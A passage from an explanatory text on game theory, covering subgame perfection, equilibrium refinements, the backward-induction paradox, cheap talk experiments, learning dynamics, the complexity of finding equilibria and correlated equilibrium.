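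We can reach the same answer from the tree by *backward induction*, which starts with the last decisions and works towards the first:

1. If player I has refused, player II gets 4 by confessing and 3 by refusing, so player II confesses and player I gets 0.
2. If player I has confessed, player II gets 2 by confessing and 0 by refusing, so player II confesses and player I gets 2.
3. Player I therefore faces a choice between 2 and 0, and confesses.

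The dilemma remains even if the prisoners can talk and player II sees player I's choice before moving. If they agree to refuse and player I does so, player II still gains by breaking the agreement. Both prisoners would be better off if player II could make a binding commitment to copy player I, but a promise isn't enough.

### An empty threat

In the next game, an entrant decides whether to enter a market that an incumbent has to itself. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can fight, for instance by slashing prices, which gives both firms −1, or accommodate the newcomer, which gives both firms 1. The incumbent has only one decision to make, so the matrix is small:

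| | Fight | Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| **Stay out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

(Enter, Accommodate) is an equilibrium, because the entrant would get 0 by staying out and the incumbent would get −1 by fighting. (Stay out, Fight) is also an equilibrium, because the entrant would get −1 by entering, and the incumbent gets 2 whatever it plans to do, since its plan matters only if the entrant enters.

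But if the entrant did enter, the incumbent would get −1 by fighting and 1 by accommodating. The threat to fight keeps the entrant out only if the entrant believes it, and a rational incumbent would not carry it out. Hillas and Kohlberg credit the economist Reinhard Selten with noticing in 1965 that two irrational expectations can each make the other look rational. The entrant stays out because it expects a fight, and the incumbent can plan to fight without lowering its payoff because it expects the entrant to stay out.

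### Subgame perfection

Selten's remedy was to require equilibrium in every part of the tree that we can treat as a game of its own. A *subgame* consists of a node and everything that follows it, provided that:

- the player who moves at the node knows that play has reached it;
- no information set lies partly inside the subgame and partly outside it.

A profile is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* if it gives a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including the whole game and any subgames that play never reaches. In the entry game, the incumbent's decision after entry is a subgame, and its only equilibrium is to accommodate. (Enter, Accommodate) is therefore the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

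Every finite extensive-form game has at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium. We can find one by replacing each of the smallest subgames with the payoffs of one of its Nash equilibria, which exist by Nash's theorem, and repeating this until we reach the start of the tree.

The procedure shows why a strategy must cover even situations that the player's own earlier moves rule out. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, player I first goes left or right. After left, player II chooses between the payoffs (3, 3) and (0, 5), with player I's payoff listed first. After right, player II can end the game at (−1, 0) or let player I choose between (4, 5) and (5, −1). Player I would choose (5, −1), so player II would end the game instead. After left, player II would choose (0, 5). Player I therefore goes left and gets 0. Player I never makes the final choice, but we can't solve the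 game without knowing what it would be. The outcome (4, 5) would leave player I better off and player II no worse off, but player II has no reason to trust player I to choose it.

Order also matters in Cournot's duopoly. Suppose firm 2 sees firm 1's output $q_1$ before choosing its own. Its best response is $(90 - q_1)/2$, so firm 1's profit is

$$q_1\left(90 - q_1 - \frac{90 - q_1}{2}\right) = \frac{q_1(90 - q_1)}{2}.$$

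Firm 1's profit is highest at an output of 45, to which firm 2 responds with 22.5. Firm 1 then earns 1,012.5 and firm 2 earns 506.25, whereas each earns 900 when they choose simultaneously. Firm 2 earns less even though it knows firm 1's output before choosing its own, because firm 1 can take advantage of firm 2's predictable response.

This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, but there are many other Nash equilibria. Firm 2 could plan to produce 40 if firm 1 produces 10, and to produce 90 if firm 1 produces anything else. Firm 1 can't make a profit if firm 2 produces 90, so it does best to produce 10, and firm 2 then earns 1,600. But if firm 1 produced 45 anyway, firm 2 would lose money by carrying out its threat. A similar threat could support the original equilibrium, in which both firms produce 30.

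In *Information Patterns and Nash Equilibria in Extensive Games*, Dubey and Kaneko (1983) proved more generally that, in a game without chance moves, every pure equilibrium outcome remains an equilibrium outcome when players can observe more of what others have done. Players can ignore the extra information, but they can also use it to make threats and promises, so new equilibria usually appear.

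### Behaviour strategies

A mixed strategy in a tree is a probability distribution over complete plans, which can be cumbersome. A *behaviour strategy* instead gives separate probabilities for the moves at each of the player's information sets.

Nash used this approach in 1951 to solve his three-player poker game. Each player puts two chips in the pot and gets one card, which is equally likely to be high or low. The players take turns either opening with a bet of two chips or passing. Once someone opens, each of the others can call by betting two chips, or drop out. The players with the highest cards among those who have bet share the pot, and if nobody bets, everyone takes their chips back.

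Nash assumed that nobody with a high card would pass up a last chance to bet. This leaves five undecided choices for each of the first two players and four for the third, so they have 32, 32 and 16 pure strategies respectively. Specifying a mixed strategy for each player would require 77 probabilities (one fewer than the number of pure strategies for each player), while behaviour strategies require only 14, which Nash called "behavior parameters". In equilibrium, if the first player passes, the second opens on a high card about 83% of the time. If both pass, the third opens on a low card about 64% of the time. On average, the first player loses 0.147 chips a hand, the second loses 0.096 and the third wins 0.243.

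Nash preferred these parameters because two different mixed strategies can produce the same behaviour. In the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, player II could toss a coin to choose between "always confess" and "always refuse", or between "copy" and "do the opposite". Player II could also wait for player I's move and then toss a coin. In all three cases, player II confesses with probability ½ whatever player I has done. The two mixed strategies link player II's responses to player I's possible moves in different ways, but this doesn't affect behaviour because player II makes only one of those responses.

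Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that behaviour strategies are sufficient if players have *perfect recall*, meaning they never forget their own moves or anything else they once knew. For every mixed strategy, such a player has a behaviour strategy that gives each endpoint the same probability, whatever the other players do.

To see why perfect recall is necessary, suppose a player picks left or right twice but has forgotten the first pick by the time of the second. The player wins if both picks are the same and an opponent guesses the wrong side. With a mixed strategy, the player can toss a coin in advance to choose between "left both times" and "right both times", and wins half the time whatever the opponent guesses. With a behaviour strategy, the two picks are independent. If the probabilities of left are $p$ and $q$, the player wins with probability $pq$ against a guess of right and $(1-p)(1-q)$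 against a guess of left. At least one of these is no higher than ¼, so no behaviour strategy can guarantee winning more than a quarter of the time.

### Trembling hands

Subgame perfection can fail to rule out empty threats and other unreasonable plans if the tree has few subgames. Selten (1975) therefore introduced a stricter requirement in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss his three-player example. Player I chooses T or B. After B, player II chooses L or R, and R ends the game. Player III moves after T, or after B and then L, and chooses U or D without knowing which of the two has happened.

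| Moves of players I and II | Player III plays U | Player III plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 2 |
| **B, then L** | 0, 0, 1 | 4, 4, 0 |
| **B, then R** | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The profile (T, R, D) is an equilibrium. Player I gets 3 and would get 1 by switching to B, player III gets 2 and would get 0 by switching, and player II never moves. But if player II got to move and expected player III to play D, player II would get 4 from L and only 1 from R. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out this equilibrium, because player III's information set connects the two sides of the tree, so the only subgame is the whole game.

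Selten's idea was that players always have a small chance of making the wrong move, as if their hands trembled. A profile of behaviour strategies is a *perfect equilibrium* if we can find a sequence of profiles that:

- gives every move a positive probability;
- approaches the original profile;
- keeps each player's original behaviour optimal at every information set.

In the example, if player I plays B by mistake with even a tiny probability, player II's choice matters and R is no longer optimal, so (T, R, D) is not perfect. If the entrant enters by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$, planning to fight lowers the incumbent's expected payoff by $2\varepsilon$. Selten proved that every finite game with perfect recall has a perfect equilibrium and every perfect equilibrium is subgame perfect.

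Trembles in a tree can also lead players to use weakly dominated strategies, because players take their own future mistakes into account. Hillas and Kohlberg describe a game by Jean-François Mertens in which two players agree on the right decision and vote on which of them should make it. If both vote for the same person, that person decides. If each votes for the other, the right decision follows automatically, and if each votes for themselves, a coin toss determines who decides. In every perfect equilibrium of the tree, at least one player votes for the other for fear of making a mistake, even though this is weakly dominated by voting for oneself and then deciding correctly. Blume and Meier (2019) point out in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* that perfect equilibria of a strategic form, unlike those of a tree, never involve weakly dominated strategies. Eric van Damme's *quasi-perfect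 equilibrium* avoids the problem by having players guard against other people's mistakes but not their own.

### What does the matrix lose?

Selten concluded that the strategic form doesn't adequately represent a game tree, because it doesn't show which equilibria are subgame perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that we should think of a matrix as a set of trees. For example, the entry matrix could also describe two firms that choose simultaneously. That game has no smaller subgames, so (Stay out, Fight) would be subgame perfect.

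This example isn't decisive, since even in the matrix we can reject "fight" as weakly dominated. Hillas and Kohlberg give a harder one. Player I can end the game at once with T, for payoffs of 5, 4, or continue with B. After B, player I chooses U or D while player II simultaneously chooses L, C or R:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |
| **B, then U** | 8, 5 | 0, 0 | 6, 3 |
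| **B, then D** | 0, 0 | 7, 6 | 6, 3 |

No row or column dominates another. If player II plays L and C with probability ½ each, player I expects 4 from U and 3.5 from D, both less than the 5 from T, so T is a best response and the profile is an equilibrium. But in the tree, everything after B is a subgame. Its equilibria give player I 8, 7 or 6, all more than 5, so player I should choose B if he or she expects any of them. If player I instead chose among the three rows in a single step, there would be no such subgame. On Selten's view these are different games, and 5, 4 may be a reasonable outcome in the single-step game but not in the tree.

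Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, took the opposite view. They listed three conditions for an equilibrium to be self-enforcing: backward induction, iterated dominance and *invariance*. Invariance means that the solution should depend only on the reduced strategic form, which leaves out redundant strategies. Hillas and Kohlberg defend invariance by imagining a player who must choose a full plan in advance. The player can think through every situation that might arise, and has the same incentives while planning as during play.

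Their best example shows how much a trivial change to a tree can matter:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **M** | 2, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose player I chooses T, M or B in one step. If player I doesn't choose T, player II moves without knowing whether player I chose M or B. Then (T, L) is subgame perfect, and even trembling-hand perfect. Player II plays L because player I may be more likely to choose B by mistake than M, and player I chooses T to avoid L.

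Player I's decision can also be split into two steps, first between T and continuing, and then between M and B. Player II knows as much as before, but everything after "continue" is now a subgame, in which M strictly dominates B. Player II should therefore expect M and play R, so player I should continue and get 4. The reduced matrix is the same for both trees, because the two strategies that start with T differ only in what player I would have done after continuing, and so always give the same payoffs. It is hard to see why rational players should care whether player I makes the choice in one step or two.

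The matrix is also enough to show what is wrong with (T, L). Roger Myerson proposed in 1978 that players should be much less likely to make a mistake that lowers their payoff more than another mistake would. If player I intends T and player II plays L, a slip to M lowers player I's payoff by 1 and a slip to B lowers it by 2. The slip to M is then much more likely, so player II should play R. Myerson called equilibria that pass this test *proper*. Kohlberg and Mertens proved that a proper equilibrium of a matrix corresponds to a *sequential equilibrium* in every tree with that matrix. In a sequential equilibrium, players respond optimally at every information set, given consistent beliefs about how play got there.

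Trembles also rule out the outcome (5, 4) in the harder example. T is a best response only if player II plays both L and C with positive probability. If player I might continue by mistake, player II is indifferent between L and C only when U has probability 6/11 after B. L and C then each give player II about 2.7, while R gives 3, so player II would never mix L and C.

So the matrix seems to contain what rational players need in these examples, although the tree often makes it much easier to see. But applying Nash equilibrium to the matrix isn't enough, and theorists still disagree about which refinement to use. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) continues Kohlberg and Mertens's approach. It requires a solution to include a quasi-perfect equilibrium and not to change when we add irrelevant strategies or players. In almost all game trees, any solution that meets these conditions must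 select from the outcomes that are stable under Mertens's later definition.

### The backward-induction paradox

Backward induction has a problem of its own, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a game from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. These payoffs fit it:

| Step | Who moves | Stop | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player I | 1, 1 | go to step 2 |
| 2 | Player II | 0, 2 | go to step 3 |
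| 3 | Player I | 3, 1 | 2, 4 |

At step 3, player I would stop and take 3. Player II would then get 1, so player II would stop at step 2 and take 2. Player I would then get 0, so player I stops immediately.

The argument for stopping relies on player II expecting player I to be rational at step 3. But player II gets to move only if player I has continued at step 1, which a rational player I would supposedly never do, so the situation itself seems to disprove player I's rationality. If player II thinks that player I will continue again with probability $r$, continuing gives player II an expected $1 + 3r$, which is better than stopping whenever $r$ is above ⅓. And if player I can foresee that player II will continue for this reason, continuing at step 1 leads to a payoff of 3 and was rational after all.

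The standard reply, based on Selten's trembling hand, is that player II can conclude that player I meant to stop and slipped. If slips are rare and independent, player I will almost certainly stop at step 3, so player II should stop at step 2. This makes backward induction consistent, but only if player II interprets the surprise as a slip. After many such surprises in a long game, independent slips become a much less plausible explanation than a player who reasons differently.

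Hillas and Kohlberg consider another reply, that rational players never make an irrational move, so what would happen after one can't affect them. This works if the move is obviously irrational, for example if stopping gives player I 3 and continuing can never give more than 2. It is less convincing in Bicchieri's game, where we can't tell whether continuing is irrational until we know how player II would respond. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Herbert Gintis stresses that the paradox requires each player not only to be rational but also to reason from the premise that the other is certain to be rational.

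In 1981 Robert Rosenthal proposed dropping this premise. He argued that players in games of perfect information should assign subjective probabilities to every later move, as they would in a one-person decision problem, and then use backward induction to choose their own. He applied this to Selten's *chain-store paradox*, in which an incumbent faces a series of potential entrants in different towns. Suppose there are 20 towns, each with the payoffs of the entry game. The incumbent has no reason to fight in the last town, so fighting in the one before it can't deter anyone, and so on back to the first. All 20 entrants therefore come in, and the incumbent gets 20. If fighting the first entrant deterred the rest, it would get −1 + 19 × 2 = 37. An entrant should stay out if it thinks the probability of a fight is above ½, and it might well think so after seeing a fight or two. Rosenthal's approach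 can therefore explain why the incumbent would fight, but its prediction depends on the entrants' beliefs.

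## Why would players play an equilibrium?

Subgame perfection and the other refinements choose among equilibria, so they take for granted that players will play one. Nash gave two reasons to expect this at the end of his 1950 doctoral thesis, but left them out of his published papers. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, reproduce the main passages. Nash's two interpretations of equilibrium make very different assumptions:

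| | Rational prediction | Mass action |
|---|---|---|
| **Occasions** | One | Many, with different people each time |
| **What players know** | The whole game, including everyone's payoffs | How well each of their own strategies tends to do |
| **How they choose** | By reasoning | By experience |
| **What a mixed strategy describes** | A player's randomisation, or other players' uncertainty | How common each strategy is in a population |
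| **Further assumption** | Only one prediction is rational | The mix of strategies in each population is stable |

### Predictions that defeat themselves

Nash asked what a rational prediction of how rational players behave would look like. He assumed that there is only one such prediction, that the players can work it out, and that knowing it gives none of them a reason to act differently. Such a prediction must be an equilibrium, because otherwise some player who believed it could gain by deviating.

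This shows that a unique rational prediction would have to be an equilibrium, but not that every game has such a prediction. Giocoli notes that Nash used the word "solution" only for games whose equilibria are interchangeable. By that standard, the concert game with Bach and Stravinsky has no solution. Even when a game has only one equilibrium, we still need a reason to think rational players would deduce it.

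### Common knowledge of rationality

Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If the game and the players' rationality are common knowledge, players can carry out every round of eliminating never-best responses. They will therefore use only rationalizable strategies, but they could use any of these.

In the three-by-three game with the best-response cycle, for example, all six strategies are rationalizable. Player I may choose Top because he is sure that player II will choose Right, while she chooses Left because she expects Top. He then gets 0, when Bottom would have given him 7. He reasons correctly but is wrong about what she will do, and common knowledge of rationality doesn't prevent such mistakes.

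### When beliefs form an equilibrium

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), Aumann and Brandenburger ask what players would have to know to play an equilibrium. They start from the observation that if rational players know each other's choices, those choices form an equilibrium. This is almost true by definition, but it requires much less than common knowledge. In one of their examples, two players are in equilibrium and know each other's choices, although one thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is irrational.

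Players usually don't know each other's exact choices, so the main results concern beliefs. In a two-player game, suppose that both players know the payoffs, know that they are both rational, and know what each believes about the other's choice. Then the two beliefs, read as mixed strategies, form a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short:

1. Suppose player II gives some probability to player I choosing $a$.
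2. Player II knows player I's payoffs and beliefs, and knows that player I is rational. So $a$ must be a best response to player I's beliefs.
3. The same argument applies with the players swapped.
4. Each belief therefore gives positive probability only to best responses to the other belief, which is Nash's test for an equilibrium.

Here the mixed strategies are only beliefs, so nobody has to randomise. No common knowledge is necessary either. This surprised people, including Aumann and Brandenburger, who had each written earlier that the game must be common knowledge.

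Things get harder with three players. Suppose players I and II play ordinary matching pennies, and player III can bet that their coins will match:

| Player III | Coins match | Coins differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Bets** | 3 | 0 |
| **Doesn't bet** | 2 | 2 |

In equilibrium, players I and II each choose heads half the time, independently. The coins match with probability ½, so betting is worth only 1.5 and player III doesn't bet. But if player III thinks the coins will match with probability ¾, betting is worth 2.25 and player III bets. Everyone can agree that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails and that player III will bet, yet these beliefs are not an equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger show that this can happen even if the payoffs, the players' rationality and all their beliefs are common knowledge.

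For three or more players they therefore add two conditions. The players must have a *common prior*, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have received different information. Their beliefs must also be common knowledge, rather than just known to everyone. Together these conditions rule out player III's belief. If player I's belief about player II's coin is common knowledge, it can't depend on which side player I has picked. With a common prior, the two coins must then be independent, and player III must think so too. If either condition is dropped, the result can fail.

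Aumann and Brandenburger admit that knowing other people's beliefs is a strong requirement, but they think players sometimes meet it. A car buyer, for example, may know which statistics about customers the salesman has seen, and so know what he expects her to do. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by chance without knowing much. But the theorems don't explain how players come to know each other's beliefs, which seems to be most of what we wanted to explain.

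### Aumann's game

One obvious way for players to learn what others will do is to talk. If they agree on an equilibrium, neither gains by breaking the agreement alone, so it seems that they should keep it. In 1990 Aumann challenged this idea with the following game:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **D** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both (C, C) and (D, D) are strict equilibria. (C, C) is *payoff dominant*, because it gives both players more than any other equilibrium. But C is risky. If the other player chooses C with probability $p$, the expected payoffs are

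$$\text{C: } 9p, \qquad \text{D: } 8p + 7(1-p) = 7 + p,$$

so C is a best response only if $p$ is at least 7/8.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced the idea of *risk dominance* to capture this. In a game with two players and two strategies each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. A player loses 1 by deviating from (C, C) and 7 by deviating from (D, D), so the products are 1 and 49, and (D, D) is risk dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, this is equivalent to choosing the strategy with the higher expected payoff when the other player is equally likely to play either strategy. Here D has an expected payoff of 7.5 and C has 4.5.

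Risk dominance can also choose between equilibria when payoff dominance can't. In the fifth example in Nash's 1951 paper, the two players prefer different equilibria. Eric van Damme points out in the seminar recorded by Kuhn and colleagues that the products of the players' losses from deviating alone are 30 at one equilibrium and 6 at the other. Nash wrote that "empirical tests" favoured the equilibrium with the larger product, but gave no details.

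Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance follows from rationality alone. Choosing C is rational for a player who is confident enough that the other will choose C, but pointing out that (C, C) is better for both doesn't give the player that confidence. In theories of team reasoning, players avoid this difficulty by asking what they should do together. Harsanyi and Selten originally gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance in games like this one.

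### Is an agreement to play C worth anything?

Suppose the players agree to play C. Aumann argued that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". A player who intends to play C wants the other to play C, for a payoff of 9 rather than 0. But a player who intends to play D also wants the other to play C, for 8 rather than 7. Both would therefore agree to play C, so hearing someone agree shouldn't change anyone's mind. Harsanyi found this convincing enough that in 1995 he gave up payoff dominance and kept only risk dominance.

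Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, discusses the two main replies to Aumann's argument. Joseph Farrell found the argument compelling if players decide what to do before they decide what to say, but less clear if they speak first. A player who says "C" and expects to be believed does best to play C, since that gives a payoff of 9 rather than 8. Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talking would still help a good deal.

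Experiments support both sides to some extent. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had students in Manchester play a game with payoffs of 1,000, 900, 700 and 0 in place of 9, 8, 7 and 0. C again requires a belief of at least 7/8. Players first announced their intentions by computer. Both announced C in 130 cases, but both then played it in only 32 (25%). The researchers also tried a game in which D always pays 800, so a player who intends to play D doesn't care what the other does and has no reason to mislead them. In that game, players kept 137 of 148 agreements to play C (93%). This is good evidence that the motive Aumann described affects whether people trust an announcement.

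Charness got a very different result in Barcelona, where only one player in each pair sent a message, in writing. One of his games was exactly Aumann's with the payoffs multiplied by ten. When the message came before either player's choice, 86% of pairs reached (C, C), compared with 17% when there were no messages. In a slightly less risky version, he also had some senders choose their action before writing their message:

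| Order | Pairs reaching (C, C) |
|---|---|
| No message | 13% |
| Action, then message | 38% |
| Message, then action | 88% |

This fits Farrell's reply well, although the difference between the first two rows wasn't significant on the most cautious test. Honesty alone doesn't explain the players' behavior, because in a Prisoner's Dilemma most senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of those who promised did so.

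Charness also tried the Manchester payoffs with his own procedure, and 84% of pairs reached (C, C). The payoffs therefore don't explain why the two experiments had different results. The explanation might be the subjects, the written messages or the fact that only one player communicated.

The players' distrust in Manchester and their trust in Barcelona were both justified. After both players in Manchester had announced C, each played it about half the time, so D was the better choice. When players in Barcelona played Aumann's exact game, senders who announced C played it 89% of the time, just above the 87.5% needed to make C worthwhile. Aumann was right that a message can be worthless in this game, but it can also be useful, depending on how people expect each other to treat it, which the payoff matrix doesn't specify.

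### Focal points

Players sometimes coordinate without talking. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate. The most popular answer was Grand Central Station at noon. Any time and place is an equilibrium if both players choose it, and players who only want to meet have no reason to prefer one to another, so payoff dominance and risk dominance don't help them choose. People succeed because one answer stands out and they expect it to stand out to others too. Schelling called such an answer a *focal point*.

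Focal points depend on things that the strategic form omits, such as the names of the strategies and the players' shared culture. A visitor who has never heard of Grand Central Station may have the same payoffs as a New Yorker but can't use the station as a focal point. Focal points explain how players can form correct beliefs about each other, but their dependence on such details makes them hard to derive from a theory. Giocoli reports that David Kreps discussed agreements and focal points as explanations of equilibrium but didn't find any of them fully convincing.

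### Mass action

Nash's mass-action interpretation avoids most of these problems because nobody has to predict what a particular opponent will do. It assumes a large population for each role in the game, with one person drawn at random from each population every time the game is played. People gradually learn how well each strategy does on average and use only the best ones. If the share of each population using each strategy is stable, every strategy in use is a best response to what the other populations do, so the shares form a Nash equilibrium. Nash expected real populations to reach equilibrium only approximately, because information is never perfect and the shares are never completely stable.

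Jörgen Weibull, another participant in the seminar, worked out when this reasoning holds. If people tend to switch to strategies that do better than average, including ones that nobody is using, then any population that has stopped changing is in equilibrium. If they only copy strategies already in use, the population may stop changing without being in equilibrium. For example, if everyone refuses to confess in the Prisoner's Dilemma, there are no confessors to copy, so nobody switches. But this state is unstable, because a single confessor would do better than everyone else and others would start to confess too. Weibull showed that under a broad class of copying rules, any stable state is an equilibrium.

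Copying includes biological inheritance, where payoffs are numbers of surviving offspring. Peter Hammerstein and Selten proved that in a standard genetic model, if natural selection with mutation converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. Animals and plants can therefore reach an equilibrium without reasoning.

All of these results are about populations that settle down. Whether they do settle down is a separate question.

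### Fictitious play and Shapley's cycle

The best-known learning rule is *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951. In each round, players choose a best response to the frequencies with which the other has used each strategy so far. In two-player zero-sum games, these frequencies always approach an equilibrium. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that they don't in general. This game has the structure of his example:

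| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In its only equilibrium, each player uses each strategy with probability ⅓. Suppose the players start at (Top, Left) and stick with their current strategy when there is a tie. Player II soon switches to Centre, player I then switches to Middle, and so on. They go through the following cells:

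| Cell | Rounds spent there |
|---|---|
| (Top, Left) | 1 |
| (Top, Centre) | 2 |
| (Middle, Centre) | 4 |
| (Middle, Right) | 7 |
| (Bottom, Right) | 12 |
| (Bottom, Left) | 19 |
| (Top, Left) | 29 |
| (Top, Centre) | 44 |

A longer history takes longer to outweigh. Each stay eventually lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so a full cycle takes about ten times as long as the previous one. The frequencies never settle. For example, Player I's share of Top keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%.

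The players could surely notice this pattern and exploit it, so fictitious play isn't a realistic model of a clever person. That leaves open whether a better rule would always work.

### Can any learning rule always reach an equilibrium?

A learning rule is *uncoupled* if players adjust their strategies without using the other players' payoffs. This is a natural restriction, because people often don't know what others want. In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule based only on current strategies converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

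Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can always find a pure equilibrium if one exists. Roughly, each player repeats their last action if nobody changed actions between those two rounds and their own action is a best response, and otherwise chooses at random. This works mostly because the players keep searching until they happen to land on an equilibrium, which could take an extremely long time in a large game.

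With only one round of memory, even this guarantee fails in all but the smallest games with three or more players. However, *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that when there are many players, a simple rule leads to a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one. Impossibility theorems usually rely on specially constructed games, so we can't infer from them how often learning fails.

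Milionis and colleagues removed the restriction to uncoupled rules in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022). They found games in which no continuous process, and no step-by-step version of one, has the Nash equilibria as its only long-run behaviour, even if the process uses everyone's payoffs. The same is true of approximate equilibria.

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) points out that this theorem is limited because it uses a demanding definition of convergence and a three-by-three game with special coincidences in its payoffs. A weaker definition requires only that play eventually approaches some equilibrium from every starting point, even if it starts next to an equilibrium and wanders far away before coming back. The paper uses complexity theory to extend the impossibility result beyond games with such coincidences.

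### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

Complexity theory studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For a two-player game, we can find an equilibrium by guessing which strategies each player uses and then checking whether some probabilities make those strategies best responses. Each check is easy, but the number of combinations to check grows quickly, from about a million when each player has 10 strategies to about $10^{30}$ when each has 50.

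There are cleverer methods, but none is known to be fast for every game. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a very close approximation to an equilibrium is *PPAD-complete* for games with three or more players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended this to exact equilibria in two-player games in 2006.

Imagine an enormous building in which each room has at most one door in and one door out. You start in a room with a door out but no door in. As you walk, you can never return to an earlier room, because that room would need an extra door in. The building is finite, so you eventually reach a dead end. But if each room's number has 100 binary digits, you may pass through as many as $2^{100}$ rooms on the way. PPAD is the class of problems that we can turn into a search for such a dead end, given a quick way to look up each room's doors.

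Finding an equilibrium belongs to this class because Brouwer's theorem has a proof that follows a path of this kind. "Complete" means that it is also one of the hardest problems in the class. A fast method for finding equilibria in all games would therefore yield a fast method for every problem in the class, and computer scientists generally assume that no such method exists.

The difficulty of finding an equilibrium matters for predicting whether players will reach one. The computer scientist Kamal Jain put it this way: "If your laptop can't find it, then neither can the market." If a learning rule always led players to an equilibrium quickly, we could find equilibria quickly by simulating that rule. So if finding them is hard, no such rule exists.

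But PPAD-completeness is a worst-case result. We can quickly solve small games, two-player zero-sum games, and games like Cournot's duopoly where eliminating dominated strategies leaves one outcome. The result gives us a reason to doubt equilibrium predictions in large games without much structure, especially if the players haven't had long to learn, but not to doubt that people could find the equilibrium of a two-by-two game.

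### Correlated equilibrium

Some learning rules do reliably reach something, but it is a broader kind of equilibrium that Aumann introduced in 1974. Imagine a mediator who picks a strategy profile at random and privately tells each player their own part. The mediator's probabilities form a *correlated equilibrium* if no player can gain by disobeying, given that the others obey. If $\pi(s)$ is the probability of profile $s$, the condition is

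$$\sum_{s_{-i}} \pi(s_i, s_{-i}) \, \bigl[ u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) - u_i(t_i, s_{-i}) \bigr] \ge 0$$

for every player $i$, every recommendation $s_i$ and every alternative $t_i$. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent of each other.

Suppose the mediator in Shapley's game chooses each of the six cells in the cycle with probability 1/6. If player I hears "Top", player II has heard either Left or Centre, with equal probability. Top and Middle each have an expected payoff of ½ and Bottom has 0, so player I cannot gain by disobeying. The same reasoning applies to every other recommendation. Each player gets ½ on average, compared with ⅓ in the Nash equilibrium, because the mediator never chooses a cell where both get nothing.

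Players can approach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator. After many rounds, player I can calculate how much more they would have gained on average by playing Middle every time they played Top. The largest average gain from any replacement of this kind is called *swap regret*. If every player's swap regret shrinks to zero, the frequencies of the profiles they have played approach the set of correlated equilibria, because zero swap regret is the condition above with observed frequencies in place of the mediator's probabilities.

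Some simple uncoupled rules lead to correlated equilibria. In one that Hart and Mas-Colell published in 2000, players switch from their last strategy to another with a probability proportional to how much better the other would have done in its place. This doesn't contradict their later impossibility theorem, which concerns Nash equilibria, because correlated equilibria are easier to reach. The players all respond to the same history, so their choices can become correlated without any agreement. Correlated equilibria are also easy to compute, since the conditions are linear inequalities.

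Many popular learning algorithms guarantee only that players won't regret failing to play one fixed strategy throughout. This leads to the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*, in which players must decide whether to obey a mediator's recommendation before they hear it. This is a much weaker requirement than being willing to obey after hearing it. Suppose two players each pick the number 1 or 2 and get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Each can also press a button that adds 0.1 to their own payoff whatever happens, so not pressing it is strictly dominated. If the mediator tosses a coin to pick a number and tells both players to choose it and not press the button, they each get 1 by obeying. A player who instead commits in advance to a fixed number and presses the button expects only 0.6. Obeying is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though both players use a strictly dominated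 strategy every time.

In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) construct learning algorithms that end up in equilibria like this. They also show that play can remain chaotic in very small games even when swap regret shrinks at the best possible rate. The long-run frequencies of play then approach the set of correlated equilibria, but players' strategies keep changing unpredictably from round to round.

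## Does the theory assume that players are selfish?

Each player pursues their own payoff, whether players reach an equilibrium by reasoning or by learning. This need not be selfish, because a player's own objectives might include feeding strangers. Many writers nevertheless describe players as selfish. *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (Chremos and Malikopoulos, 2022) calls the agents of game theory selfish, but it defines a rational player as one who makes decisions "in pursuit of their own objectives", which doesn't mean the same thing.

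It helps to separate three claims:

1. Players have consistent preferences.
2. Players choose what they most prefer, given their beliefs.
3. Players care only about themselves.

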